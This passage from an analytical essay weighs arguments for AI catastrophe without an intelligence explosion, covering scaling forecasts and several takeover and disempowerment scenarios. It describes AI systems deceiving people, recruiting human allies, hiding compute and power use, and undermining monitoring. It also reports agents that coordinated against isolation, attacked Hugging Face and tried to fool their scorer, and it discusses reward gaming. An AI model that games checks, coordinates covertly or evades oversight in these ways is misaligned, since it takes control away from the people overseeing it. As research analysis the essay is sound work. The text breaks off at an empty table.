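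These updated forecasts are weaker evidence for growth without self-improvement than they look. One of Cotra's main reasons for changing her forecast in 2022 was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most of AI research, because it would then quickly acquire the other abilities. Crox's recalculation gives human-level AI in 2030, but he used a model by Tom Davidson that adds self-improvement to Cotra's. In Davidson's original version, that addition brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on self-improvement would have to remove it and keep only the corrected growth rates.

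### Scaling laws

Cotra also assumed that models would keep getting better as developers used more computation. The main support for this comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation that goes into training. In their simplest form, leaving out the error that no model could remove, they are power laws:

$$L = aC^{-\alpha}$$

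Here $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computation, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the error by 11%, and halving the error takes a million times as much. Each further reduction of 11% takes ten times as much computation as the one before, so the error falls steadily only if computation grows exponentially.

Thorstad thinks this fits his case. A power law falls well short of hyperbolic growth, and with the usual constants it also falls short of the proportional gains that Chalmers's argument needs. He adds that most researchers who study scaling laws doubt that the present growth of inputs will continue, and that any one of several inputs can become a bottleneck. A common form of the law shows how. With $N$ for the size of the model and $D$ for the amount of data,

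$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If developers run out of data, the last term stops shrinking, and no increase in the size of the model will remove it.

Thorstad is right that the scaling laws don't describe an explosion. But a small reduction in prediction error may reflect a large gain in ability, because a model that has already learned grammar and common facts can reduce its error further only by predicting harder things, such as the next step of a proof. People who expect scaling to produce human-level AI need the trend to continue far enough, but they don't need it to accelerate, so their view is compatible with Thorstad's reading of the laws.

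Nobody knows how low a model's prediction error must be to correspond to human-level ability, and this is the weak point in the scaling argument. Biological anchors are one way to guess, but the resulting estimates are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

### The trends in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation for its initial training than its predecessor. Some people took this to mean that scaling was over, while others blamed temporary limits, such as the time it takes to build data centres.

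The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained six points a year. Since 2024 the index has risen linearly while inputs have grown exponentially, the same pattern Thorstad found in chess and weather forecasting. This pattern is also very useful to forecasters because a linear trend is easy to extrapolate.

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR has each model attempt each task about eight times, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human's time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the time horizon doubled about every seven months until the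 middle of 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

The longest horizon estimates are unreliable. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of these at least once and four reliably. METR also had to estimate the human time for many of the long tasks instead of measuring it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

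Cotra argues that a project that would take one person a year is usually a collection of smaller tasks, whereas the work of debugging one program is hard to divide among people. AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length by dividing up the work and keeping good records. She doubts that this would work completely, but if it works even fairly well, measured horizons could rise sharply while the underlying ability improves at its usual pace. A steeper curve would then be poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

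### From benchmarks to dangerous abilities

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and have fairly clear goals. Wiblin points out that AI is probably best at such tasks, since the answers are easy to check. The people who set the human times were also new to the code. Someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would make the AI look less impressive. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate always succeeds at a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest, so we can't assume a second attempt will usually work.

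AI does much worse at jobs with vague goals and slow feedback. Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it missed deadlines for ordering food and bought 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone prove little, but Wiblin thinks the AI managers gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. In AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks.

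The café may be a better guide to the risk of catastrophe than the coding tests. An AI that tried to take control from humans would have to carry out a long plan against opponents who adapt, with few chances to practise. We can't predict from the benchmark trend when AI will be able to do that. Wiblin says AI is improving at messy work, but nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap with clean work is growing or shrinking. The trend is better evidence about technical skills whose results a computer can check, such as hacking. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) suggests that METR's figures may even be too low for this kind of work.

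The benchmarks support short timelines for AI that excels at some dangerous tasks, but they support them much less clearly for AI that is human-level overall. Whether AI with such uneven abilities could overpower humanity is a separate question.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits in 2024: electrical power, chip production, data, and unavoidable delays inside very large training runs. It concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ calculations, 6.3 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, would probably be possible by 2030, with power the first limit reached and chips the next. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2030, they add another 4.8 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to about eleven of the twelve orders of magnitude.

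Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they had 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. For their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from a level that is already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

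Some limits could arrive sooner. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation, but Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues on economic grounds that developers won't want runs longer than about nine months, which they would reach around 2027. Larger data centres also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

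Growth could slow without stopping. Chips have recently given 49% more performance per dollar each year, so developers could train larger models even with a fixed budget. The table shows roughly how much a slowdown would matter. It starts with GPT-3 in 2020, has effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year until 2029, and then changes the rate. None of the rows includes any acceleration.

| After 2029 | Growth a year | Twelve orders of magnitude reached | Fifteen reached |
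|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 10.7-fold | 2032 | 2035 |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve threefold a year | 4.5-fold | 2033 | 2038 |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve 30% a year | 1.9-fold | 2039 | 2049 |

The bottom row allows for the possibility that slower growth in computing power might also slow progress in algorithms. Even in the slowest case, human-level AI arrives before the middle of the century. These dates are only as reliable as the anchors, and they would be much too early if AI needs something other than more computing power to do messy work. But an end to the spending boom is not enough, on its own, to justify expecting human-level AI to take until 2100.

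### Whether this is still growth without self-improvement

Anthropic says that its model Claude writes 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products and research systems, so recent progress is recursive in a loose sense. Evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic by October 2026 makes it even harder to attribute the newest trends to humans alone.

The growth rates in the table are less affected, because they rest mainly on data from 2020 to 2025, and AI gave researchers little measurable help for most of that time. The faster rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index also began in September 2024, before coding agents were very useful. If AI stopped helping researchers, progress would presumably return to roughly those earlier rates.

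Wiblin quotes an AI researcher who said that work that took a year of their doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. Yet better tools like these have only kept overall progress roughly constant. If the remaining problems keep getting harder, progress may fall below the old trend unless AI helps with the research. The middle and bottom rows of the table would then be better guides than the top one.

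This would make human-level AI depend on self-improvement in a weak sense, but not on the singularity hypothesis. If AI's help only offsets the rising difficulty of research, progress is steady, whereas the hypothesis requires it to accelerate. Wiblin suggests that even the sudden jump in Anthropic's internal test scores with Claude Mythos may have come from the model's size, which was reportedly about five times that of its predecessor. Size probably explains that one jump at most, since METR didn't think training computation caused the acceleration over the whole year.

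### The urgency hurdle

The scaling forecasts are a good answer to Thorstad's doubts about acting today against a distant danger. They put human-level AI within about 25 years, and in some cases within ten, without assuming an intelligence explosion. Preparation can be urgent even if these dates are uncertain. In 2022 Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and if that is right, people who wait until the 2040s to prepare run a substantial risk of being too late. The forecasts also greatly weaken Thorstad's suggestion that future generations will be richer and better informed, because most of the people who would have to act are already alive.

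His worry that early safety work will become irrelevant, as work on expert systems largely did, is more serious. But early work is most likely to stay relevant if human-level AI arrives soon, which is when the work is most urgent. If human-level AI comes from scaling up present systems, the dangerous systems will be similar to those that researchers can study now. If it requires a new approach, today's research may well be wasted, but then forecasts based on scaling are also wrong and human-level AI will probably arrive later.

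The record since 2020 mostly supports this. Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's forecast on the grounds that some new approach would make her calculations obsolete, and according to the retrospective, none had by 2026. But the reasoning models of 2024 changed how companies train AI. A safety researcher who in 2020 had studied only how models predict text would have missed the problems that arise when developers reward a model for completing long tasks, but would still have been far better prepared than one who had studied expert systems.

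Thorstad's argument is a poor reason to postpone early work, but it still has some force when choosing particular projects. A technique that works only on one year's models may not be worth much, even if human-level AI is ten years away. A funder could reasonably prefer to train researchers or develop testing methods that carry over from one generation of models to the next.

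## Whether AI at roughly human level could overpower humanity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that even without an intelligence explosion, several hundred million human-level AI systems might be able to defeat humanity. One such system would be no more able to do so than one clever person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he makes clear that by "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that AI systems cooperate to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would want to, and asks whether they would succeed.

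### How many copies there could be

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who has just trained a human-level AI already has enough chips to run a great many copies. Write $C$ for the computation used in training, $c$ for the calculations per second that one copy needs to work at human speed, and $T$ for the running time in seconds. The number of copies is

$$N = \frac{C}{cT}$$

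Karnofsky takes his inputs from Cotra's biological anchors and assumes $10^{30}$ calculations for training and $10^{14}$ per second to run each copy. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the computation used for training would be enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The developer would still have the chips after that year, so the copies could keep running. If training took only three months, the developer would have four times as many chips than a year-long run would need, enough to run almost 1.3 billion copies at once.

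These inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that each copy takes a tenth as much compute to run as in Cotra's central estimate, and his training run is five times the size of the largest that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The table shows the results with Epoch AI's figure and Cotra's central estimate, and when each copy takes a hundred times as much compute to run.

| Assumptions | Training computation | Calculations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
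|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | $10^{30}$ | $10^{14}$ | 317 million |
| Karnofsky's, with copies 100 times as costly | $10^{30}$ | $10^{16}$ | 3.2 million |
| Epoch AI's largest run, Cotra's running cost | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $10^{15}$ | 6.3 million |
| The same, with copies 100 times as costly | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $10^{17}$ | 63,000 |

The computation needed to run a model could realistically rise a hundredfold, because reasoning models get better answers by doing more computation each time someone uses them. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers increase this computation a hundredfold, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same point. Ord also cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to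 train a leading model could run "millions" of copies, which is closer to the middle rows than to Karnofsky's figure.

In the bottom row, AI doesn't come close to outnumbering humanity. Copies that never sleep can work more than four times as many hours as people with full-time jobs, so 63,000 of them could do the work of about 280,000 people, the workforce of a very large company.

High running costs would also make it harder for AI to multiply. Karnofsky expects AI copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could quickly bring their number into the billions. But Ord thinks the first human-level systems may cost more than the people they could replace, and an AI that costs more to run than it earns can't pay for another copy.

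This protection may not last. Developers might use the extra computation during training instead, and the finished model could still be cheap to run. Costs also fall over time. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold a year. If running costs fell as quickly, a hundredfold difference would disappear in a little over three years, during which researchers could study human-level AI while it was still rare.

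### What the copies could do

AI systems would have advantages besides their numbers. A new copy starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a new employee takes years to educate. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that AIs doing research may have better memories, learn faster and need to specialise less than human researchers. In principle, a developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which would help with work that is hard to divide.

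Karnofsky acknowledges that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, and thinks the AIs would need a base with servers and factories that people couldn't shut down. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises, and have them buy property and rent servers in their own names. They might also use a company's servers for their own plans while appearing to work for it. If they already operated military drones, they might be able to defend territory. Most of them would behave well until they had a good chance of winning, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

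Karnofsky doesn't think keeping human-level AI rare would be safe either. If plenty of computing power is for sale, a single escaped AI could make money, rent servers and copy itself. Ord's point about running costs applies here too, since an escaped AI that needs a hundred times as much computing power has to find a hundred times as many servers.

Karnofsky's own figures make it doubtful that a huge population of AIs could hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, as he also suggests. Suppose a chip performs $10^{15}$ calculations a second and uses a kilowatt of power, including cooling. A million copies would then need 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as a small city uses. All 317 million would need over 30 gigawatts, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors. A big group of AIs could hardly keep its power supply secret, so it would have to pass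 as an ordinary electricity customer or stay inside a company that believed it controlled the AIs.

### Which doubts about an intelligence explosion still apply

Diminishing returns to research don't limit the number of copies, because copying a file doesn't require new ideas. Even if intelligence grows slowly with computing power, as Thorstad argues, that doesn't limit the number either, since the copies don't have to become any smarter. His low prior for the singularity hypothesis also doesn't apply, because Karnofsky's first step doesn't predict unusual growth.

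These doubts apply again if the AIs have to do a lot of research before they can win. Karnofsky suggests that they could find ways to run more copies on the same chips, which could lead to "explosive growth in the number of AIs". That is very close to an intelligence explosion, so the earlier points about the returns parameter apply to it. But his argument doesn't need this step if there are enough original copies.

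Physical bottlenecks are a much more serious problem for Karnofsky's argument. Thorstad argues against fast self-improvement partly on the grounds that it takes time to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate and distribute energy. An AI population would have to do all of this too if it wanted more chips or an army of robots. Three hundred million engineers could design a chip factory very quickly, but building it would still take them more than a week.

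Developing a new weapon also requires experiments in the physical world, which take just as long however many researchers there are. An AI could avoid this delay by taking over existing weapons, so the need for experiments protects people better against new technology than against the misuse of old technology.

These bottlenecks all limit how quickly AI can become stronger, but they don't reduce what people have already built and put under its control. Shortly after the first human-level AI, AI might control little more than data centres, whereas thirty years later it could control robots, factories and much of the world's weaponry. The physical bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against a sudden takeover than against a late one.

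### Killing everyone and taking control

Thorstad's second challenge is to show that less powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and it applies even to a huge population of human-level AIs. His example is Carlsmith's argument, which replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith hasn't shown in enough detail that these would be sufficient. He also draws a comparison with nuclear war, which he takes from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Karnofsky cites the same book and agrees that civilisation is robust, but he thinks a rival population with human abilities is one of the very few things that could bring it down for good.

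A team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined the extinction question in more detail. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear weapons supported the hypothesis, because some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

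However, the team couldn't rule out extinction through a combination of engineered diseases, or through the large-scale release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Either would be immensely difficult. The AI would have to

- aim at extinction,
- control the physical systems that create the threat,
- persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough, and
- keep going without human support.

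The last requirement seems especially hard for AI at roughly human level. Chips break, power stations need fuel and repairs, and people still do most of the physical work. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them would soon stop running. Karnofsky expects AIs to acquire factories and robots, partly because building them will be profitable. But the physical bottlenecks would slow this, and replacing human labour in every industry that supports a data centre might take decades.

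Disempowerment doesn't require this killing. An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't establish that the rest would follow. The nuclear comparison is mainly about the difficulty of killing everyone and preventing a recovery. Survivors could rebuild after a nuclear war, whereas an AI that had defeated humanity would still be there to oppose them.

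So Thorstad's comparison is a strong argument against quick extinction but a much weaker one against loss of control. His demand for more detail is still fair, because loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Until the AI could replace human workers, it would have to keep control of billions of people who could sabotage the power supply or refuse to make chips. This isn't impossible, since dictatorships also depend on workers and some last for generations. But Karnofsky explains how a takeover might begin in far more detail than how it would last.

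### What the attack on Hugging Face showed

Karnofsky also assumes the AIs would work together, but says little about how, beyond suggesting they could email one another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

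METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR separately examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started. More than 90% quickly joined in, even though the agents recognised that the attack wasn't part of their assigned tasks.

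The agents cooperated although nobody had told them to. They divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed parts of these on to other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is strong evidence that AI agents with separate tasks can coordinate without a person organising them.

The incident is weaker evidence about AIs in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board, and nobody knows how many others would have joined if they had found it. All of them were OpenAI's agents, and the ones that organised the attack shared the goal of fooling the program that scored their work. They also weren't especially good at working together. They sometimes got into conflicts, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much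 distracted them. They devoted much of their effort to getting past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't put in place.

The attack also fell far short of RAND's requirements for extinction. The agents weren't trying to harm humanity, and METR didn't report that they controlled any dangerous physical system. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, this was meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They depended entirely on computers that people kept running. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

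Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the AI cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring as the company handed them more work. Eventually, governments and armies might depend on systems that the hidden agents controlled.

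One commenter asked how AI would take power, and doubted that most of the possible methods would be available within six months. Another thought Cotra was predicting only the hidden operation by then, not the takeover. That reading makes her forecast more plausible, but it also shows why "more than 50%" is hard to interpret, since coordination and deception may be half of the things a takeover requires without being half of the difficulty. Her scenario also relies on future models being more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so she isn't describing a takeover by present systems. But ordinary progress could produce such models without an intelligence explosion.

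### Whether other AIs would defend us

If growth is gradual, the AIs that turn against people will probably face other AIs of similar ability. If a company with a fifth of the world's AI computing power lost control of every copy it runs, other people would still have four times as many, assuming each copy needs the same amount of computing power. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments doesn't help if their AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to cooperate against us. The relevant comparison is then between the strength of all the AIs together and that of humans.

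His reply is correct if control fails almost everywhere, but much less convincing if it fails at only one company. We can't tell from the Hugging Face attack which is more likely. Companies that train AI in similar ways may produce AI with similar faults, and an AI that stays loyal to its developer may not be good at defending everyone else. But having many defenders helps even if some are untrustworthy, and slower progress gives people more time to find out which ones they can trust. An intelligence explosion would increase the risk mainly by giving one project's AI a decisive lead over these defenders.

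## Catastrophe through slow growth and many systems

Several writers think humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI gained a decisive lead. In their arguments, AI improves over years or decades, and many companies and governments use it. They have to answer Thorstad's first objection, that slower growth gives rivals time to compete and people time to notice problems.

### Christiano's two catastrophes

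Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two catastrophes of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first happens because machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, it can find by trial and error what lowers reported crime, but the amount of crime a police force prevents is harder to measure. A force that relies on AI may at first catch more criminals, but later the easiest way to improve its numbers may be to suppress complaints and hide its failures. Similarly, investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have some influence.

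People can correct a bad measure when they notice it. But Christiano expects that finding better measures will eventually become too hard for humans, who will leave it to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. People would get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Human intentions would gradually stop having much effect on the future.

The second catastrophe involves AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well, so training may not remove influence-seeking. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless would reward them for seeming harmless, whether or not they are. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to make themselves useful until society couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack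 might then cause a few automated systems to fail, which would put others in conditions they never met in training, and the failures would spread. There might also be no visible disaster, and military leaders might just find that nothing happens when they give an order.

Neither catastrophe requires an intelligence explosion or a singleton. But both assume that AI systems will together become better than people at reasoning about the world, so Christiano still expects something like superintelligence, spread across the economy. He also calls fast takeoff a key risk factor and thinks faster progress makes all of these problems worse, though he writes that he is "scared even if we have several years".

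### Arguments from power-seeking

The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in 2024 that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he doesn't assume superintelligence. His argument has five premises:

- By 2100, people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity.
- If they are able to build it, they will.
- If they build it, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it doesn't try to do what its designers want.
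- If so, some misaligned AI with this ability will try to disempower humanity.
- If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The last premise is almost true by definition, because Dung counts an AI as able to disempower humanity only if an attempt would succeed. He thinks the first premise holds if AI is better than humans in some areas that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, research or military strategy. He says self-improvement would make such AI more dangerous, but that the premise doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

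Dung points out that the chance of all his premises being true is a lower bound on the chance of his conclusion, though he doesn't put numbers on them. If the last premise is certain, giving each of the other four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, yields a lower bound of 41%, while giving each a 50% chance yields about 6%.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, treats power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate arguments. An intelligence explosion would be one reason to expect AI capable enough to seize power. But AI could also become powerful because there are so many systems, or because people voluntarily give it control of things like military drones. So the power-seeking argument doesn't need superintelligence, although superintelligence would strengthen it.

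Bales and his co-authors also explain how an AI might acquire goals that nobody intended. Developers can reward the wrong thing, as when a system trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. One learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These examples are good evidence that developers can fail to give a system the goals they had in mind, but much weaker evidence that such a system would seek power over people. Bales and his co-authors advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility, not proof or very high probability.

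### Losing influence without a takeover

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could lead to "gradual disempowerment", a catastrophe similar to Christiano's first. It doesn't require any AI to seek power or deceive anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to keep them going, and AI could end that dependence.

Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and companies have less reason to produce things for people. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some power even over a dictator. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on AI police could ignore its citizens more easily, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. Ideas now have to spread through people, so ideas that badly harm the people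 who hold them have some tendency to die out. If AI writes most of what people read and keeps many of them company, this check weakens.

These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that need few human workers could use their wealth to lobby for favourable laws, and AI could persuade voters to accept those laws.

The argument assumes that AI can outcompete people in almost every role, which requires at least human-level AI but not superintelligence. Disempowerment may not take long either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that "gradual" here is like "slow" in "slow takeoff", which can mean only a handful of years.

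People might still do well in such an economy by living on pensions and investments, as many retired people do now, but only if the law went on protecting their property when nobody needed their labour. It might, but the example of retired people doesn't show this, because they live in states that depend on workers who expect to retire.

The argument explains less well why people wouldn't use AI to protect themselves. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask whether they are losing influence and what to do about it. People might still lose control despite excellent advice, if each company or country knew that the competition was harmful but would lose too much by leaving it. A small group of owners could also keep control and exclude everyone else, which would be terrible for most people but wouldn't put AI in charge. If AI systems don't do what their owners want, the argument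 becomes closer to Christiano's second catastrophe.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a more general distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The usual hypothesis is that AI causes a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms slowly weaken economic and political institutions until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. AI could cause this kind of damage without being superintelligent or even reaching human level.

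That makes the early steps of the accumulative hypothesis easier to accept but the last step harder. Before 2008, the financial system became steadily more fragile without anyone correcting it, and a shock then nearly brought it down, but it recovered. If a society collapses and no powerful AI is there to oppose the survivors, we need some other reason to think they could never rebuild.

### Many rivals and many chances to fail

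Thorstad's hurdle looks different when catastrophe doesn't require a single winner. In Dung's argument, rivals add to the danger, because every developer of sufficiently powerful AI has to give it the right goals, and one failure is enough to make his third premise true.

Suppose twenty projects each have an independent 5% chance of building misaligned AI. The chance that at least one does so is 64%, but the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Any misaligned AI would therefore probably come from only a few projects, and it would face the AI of all the others. If instead all twenty projects use the same flawed method and so succeed or fail together, the chance of any failure is only 5%, but nobody would have aligned AI to defend us if it happened.

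Under Dung's definition, an AI is able to disempower humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. In a world full of loyal AI, it would have to be far more powerful to satisfy his first premise than if it faced humans alone, so it isn't enough to show that AI will be better than unaided humans at hacking or persuasion.

Christiano would reply that the defenders may not be loyal. Once humans can no longer spot influence-seeking AI themselves, they have to use AI systems to look for it, and training could make some of those systems influence-seeking too. This is a good reason to expect failures to be correlated, but we don't know how strongly.

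Gradual disempowerment avoids the problem because it doesn't require AI systems to cooperate. Companies and armies adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, and having more rivals would probably speed up adoption. Only the second half of Thorstad's hurdle, that people have time to notice and respond, is much of an objection to this argument.

### Whether warnings would lead to action

A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice failures, but the failures have to be visible. Christiano worries that if developers become good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alert everyone before a failure too large to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a hypothetical example in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), in which a safety technology prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody stops companies from building more powerful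 AI, and in 2040 a new system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Even a visible accident may not lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think it has to be clear that AI caused the accident and that developers couldn't easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. The attack on Hugging Face meets the first condition but probably not the second, since keeping the agents properly apart looks like an easy fix. Size matters too, but the accidents large enough to persuade everyone are the least likely, and the response doesn't always match the harm. Cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal everywhere, while the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured nobody but did great damage to the American nuclear industry.

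Pointing to hidden failures is a good reply to Thorstad when AI is deliberately concealing its aims, but not in the case of gradual disempowerment, because people would certainly notice falling wages and losing their jobs. Many of them could still vote. They might misunderstand the cause or support badly designed reforms, as Christiano expects, but they would have many years to try others.

So the argument depends heavily on competition, which can stop people from acting on what they know. Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. A company that leaves the industry gives up all its profits to reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, and if its customers move to the other nine, the risk may not fall at all. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Dung adds that AI is harder to ban than nuclear weapons, which require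 large projects, have little commercial value and are obviously dangerous.

But competition is also less severe when growth is slow, because a country that pauses for six months falls only a little behind an equal rival. Countries are still tempted to leave caution to others, but they give up much less by being cautious and have more time to negotiate and verify an agreement. On this point, Thorstad's hurdle is stronger than the replies to it suggest.

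### When dependence becomes permanent

People who respond too late may be unable to undo what they have done. On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. Together, those employees would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to replace them. People would also have no other way to get the work done.

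This would happen gradually. Early on, a company that distrusts its AI could hire people again at some cost. After a generation, there might be nobody left with the necessary training, and other companies and services would depend on the same AI. Each step could look reasonable, and it might be hard to identify when it became too late to go back.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating to AI isn't enough to disempower people permanently. People may keep the right to make decisions, alternatives to the AI they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all of these. Human workers also keep some influence while AI still needs them. A more complete and lasting loss of control would therefore require AI that depends less on people.

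Christiano's 100 billion employees meet this requirement because they are already stronger than humanity. Weaker AI might make the outcome extremely hard to reverse, but not impossible. Arguments that don't assume superintelligence at the start therefore still tend to need something close to it eventually, at least if the outcome is to be permanent, though it can arrive slowly.

### An estimate from survival stories

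Cappelen and colleagues approach the probability from the other direction, by asking how humanity might survive. They identify four main ways, or "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
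- Oversight: some AI has such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Let $s_1$ to $s_4$ be the chances that each succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

One imaginary forecaster, the "alignment fan", gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The chance that none of them comes true is then $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 21.6%. The table shows how much this figure varies with the inputs.

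| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
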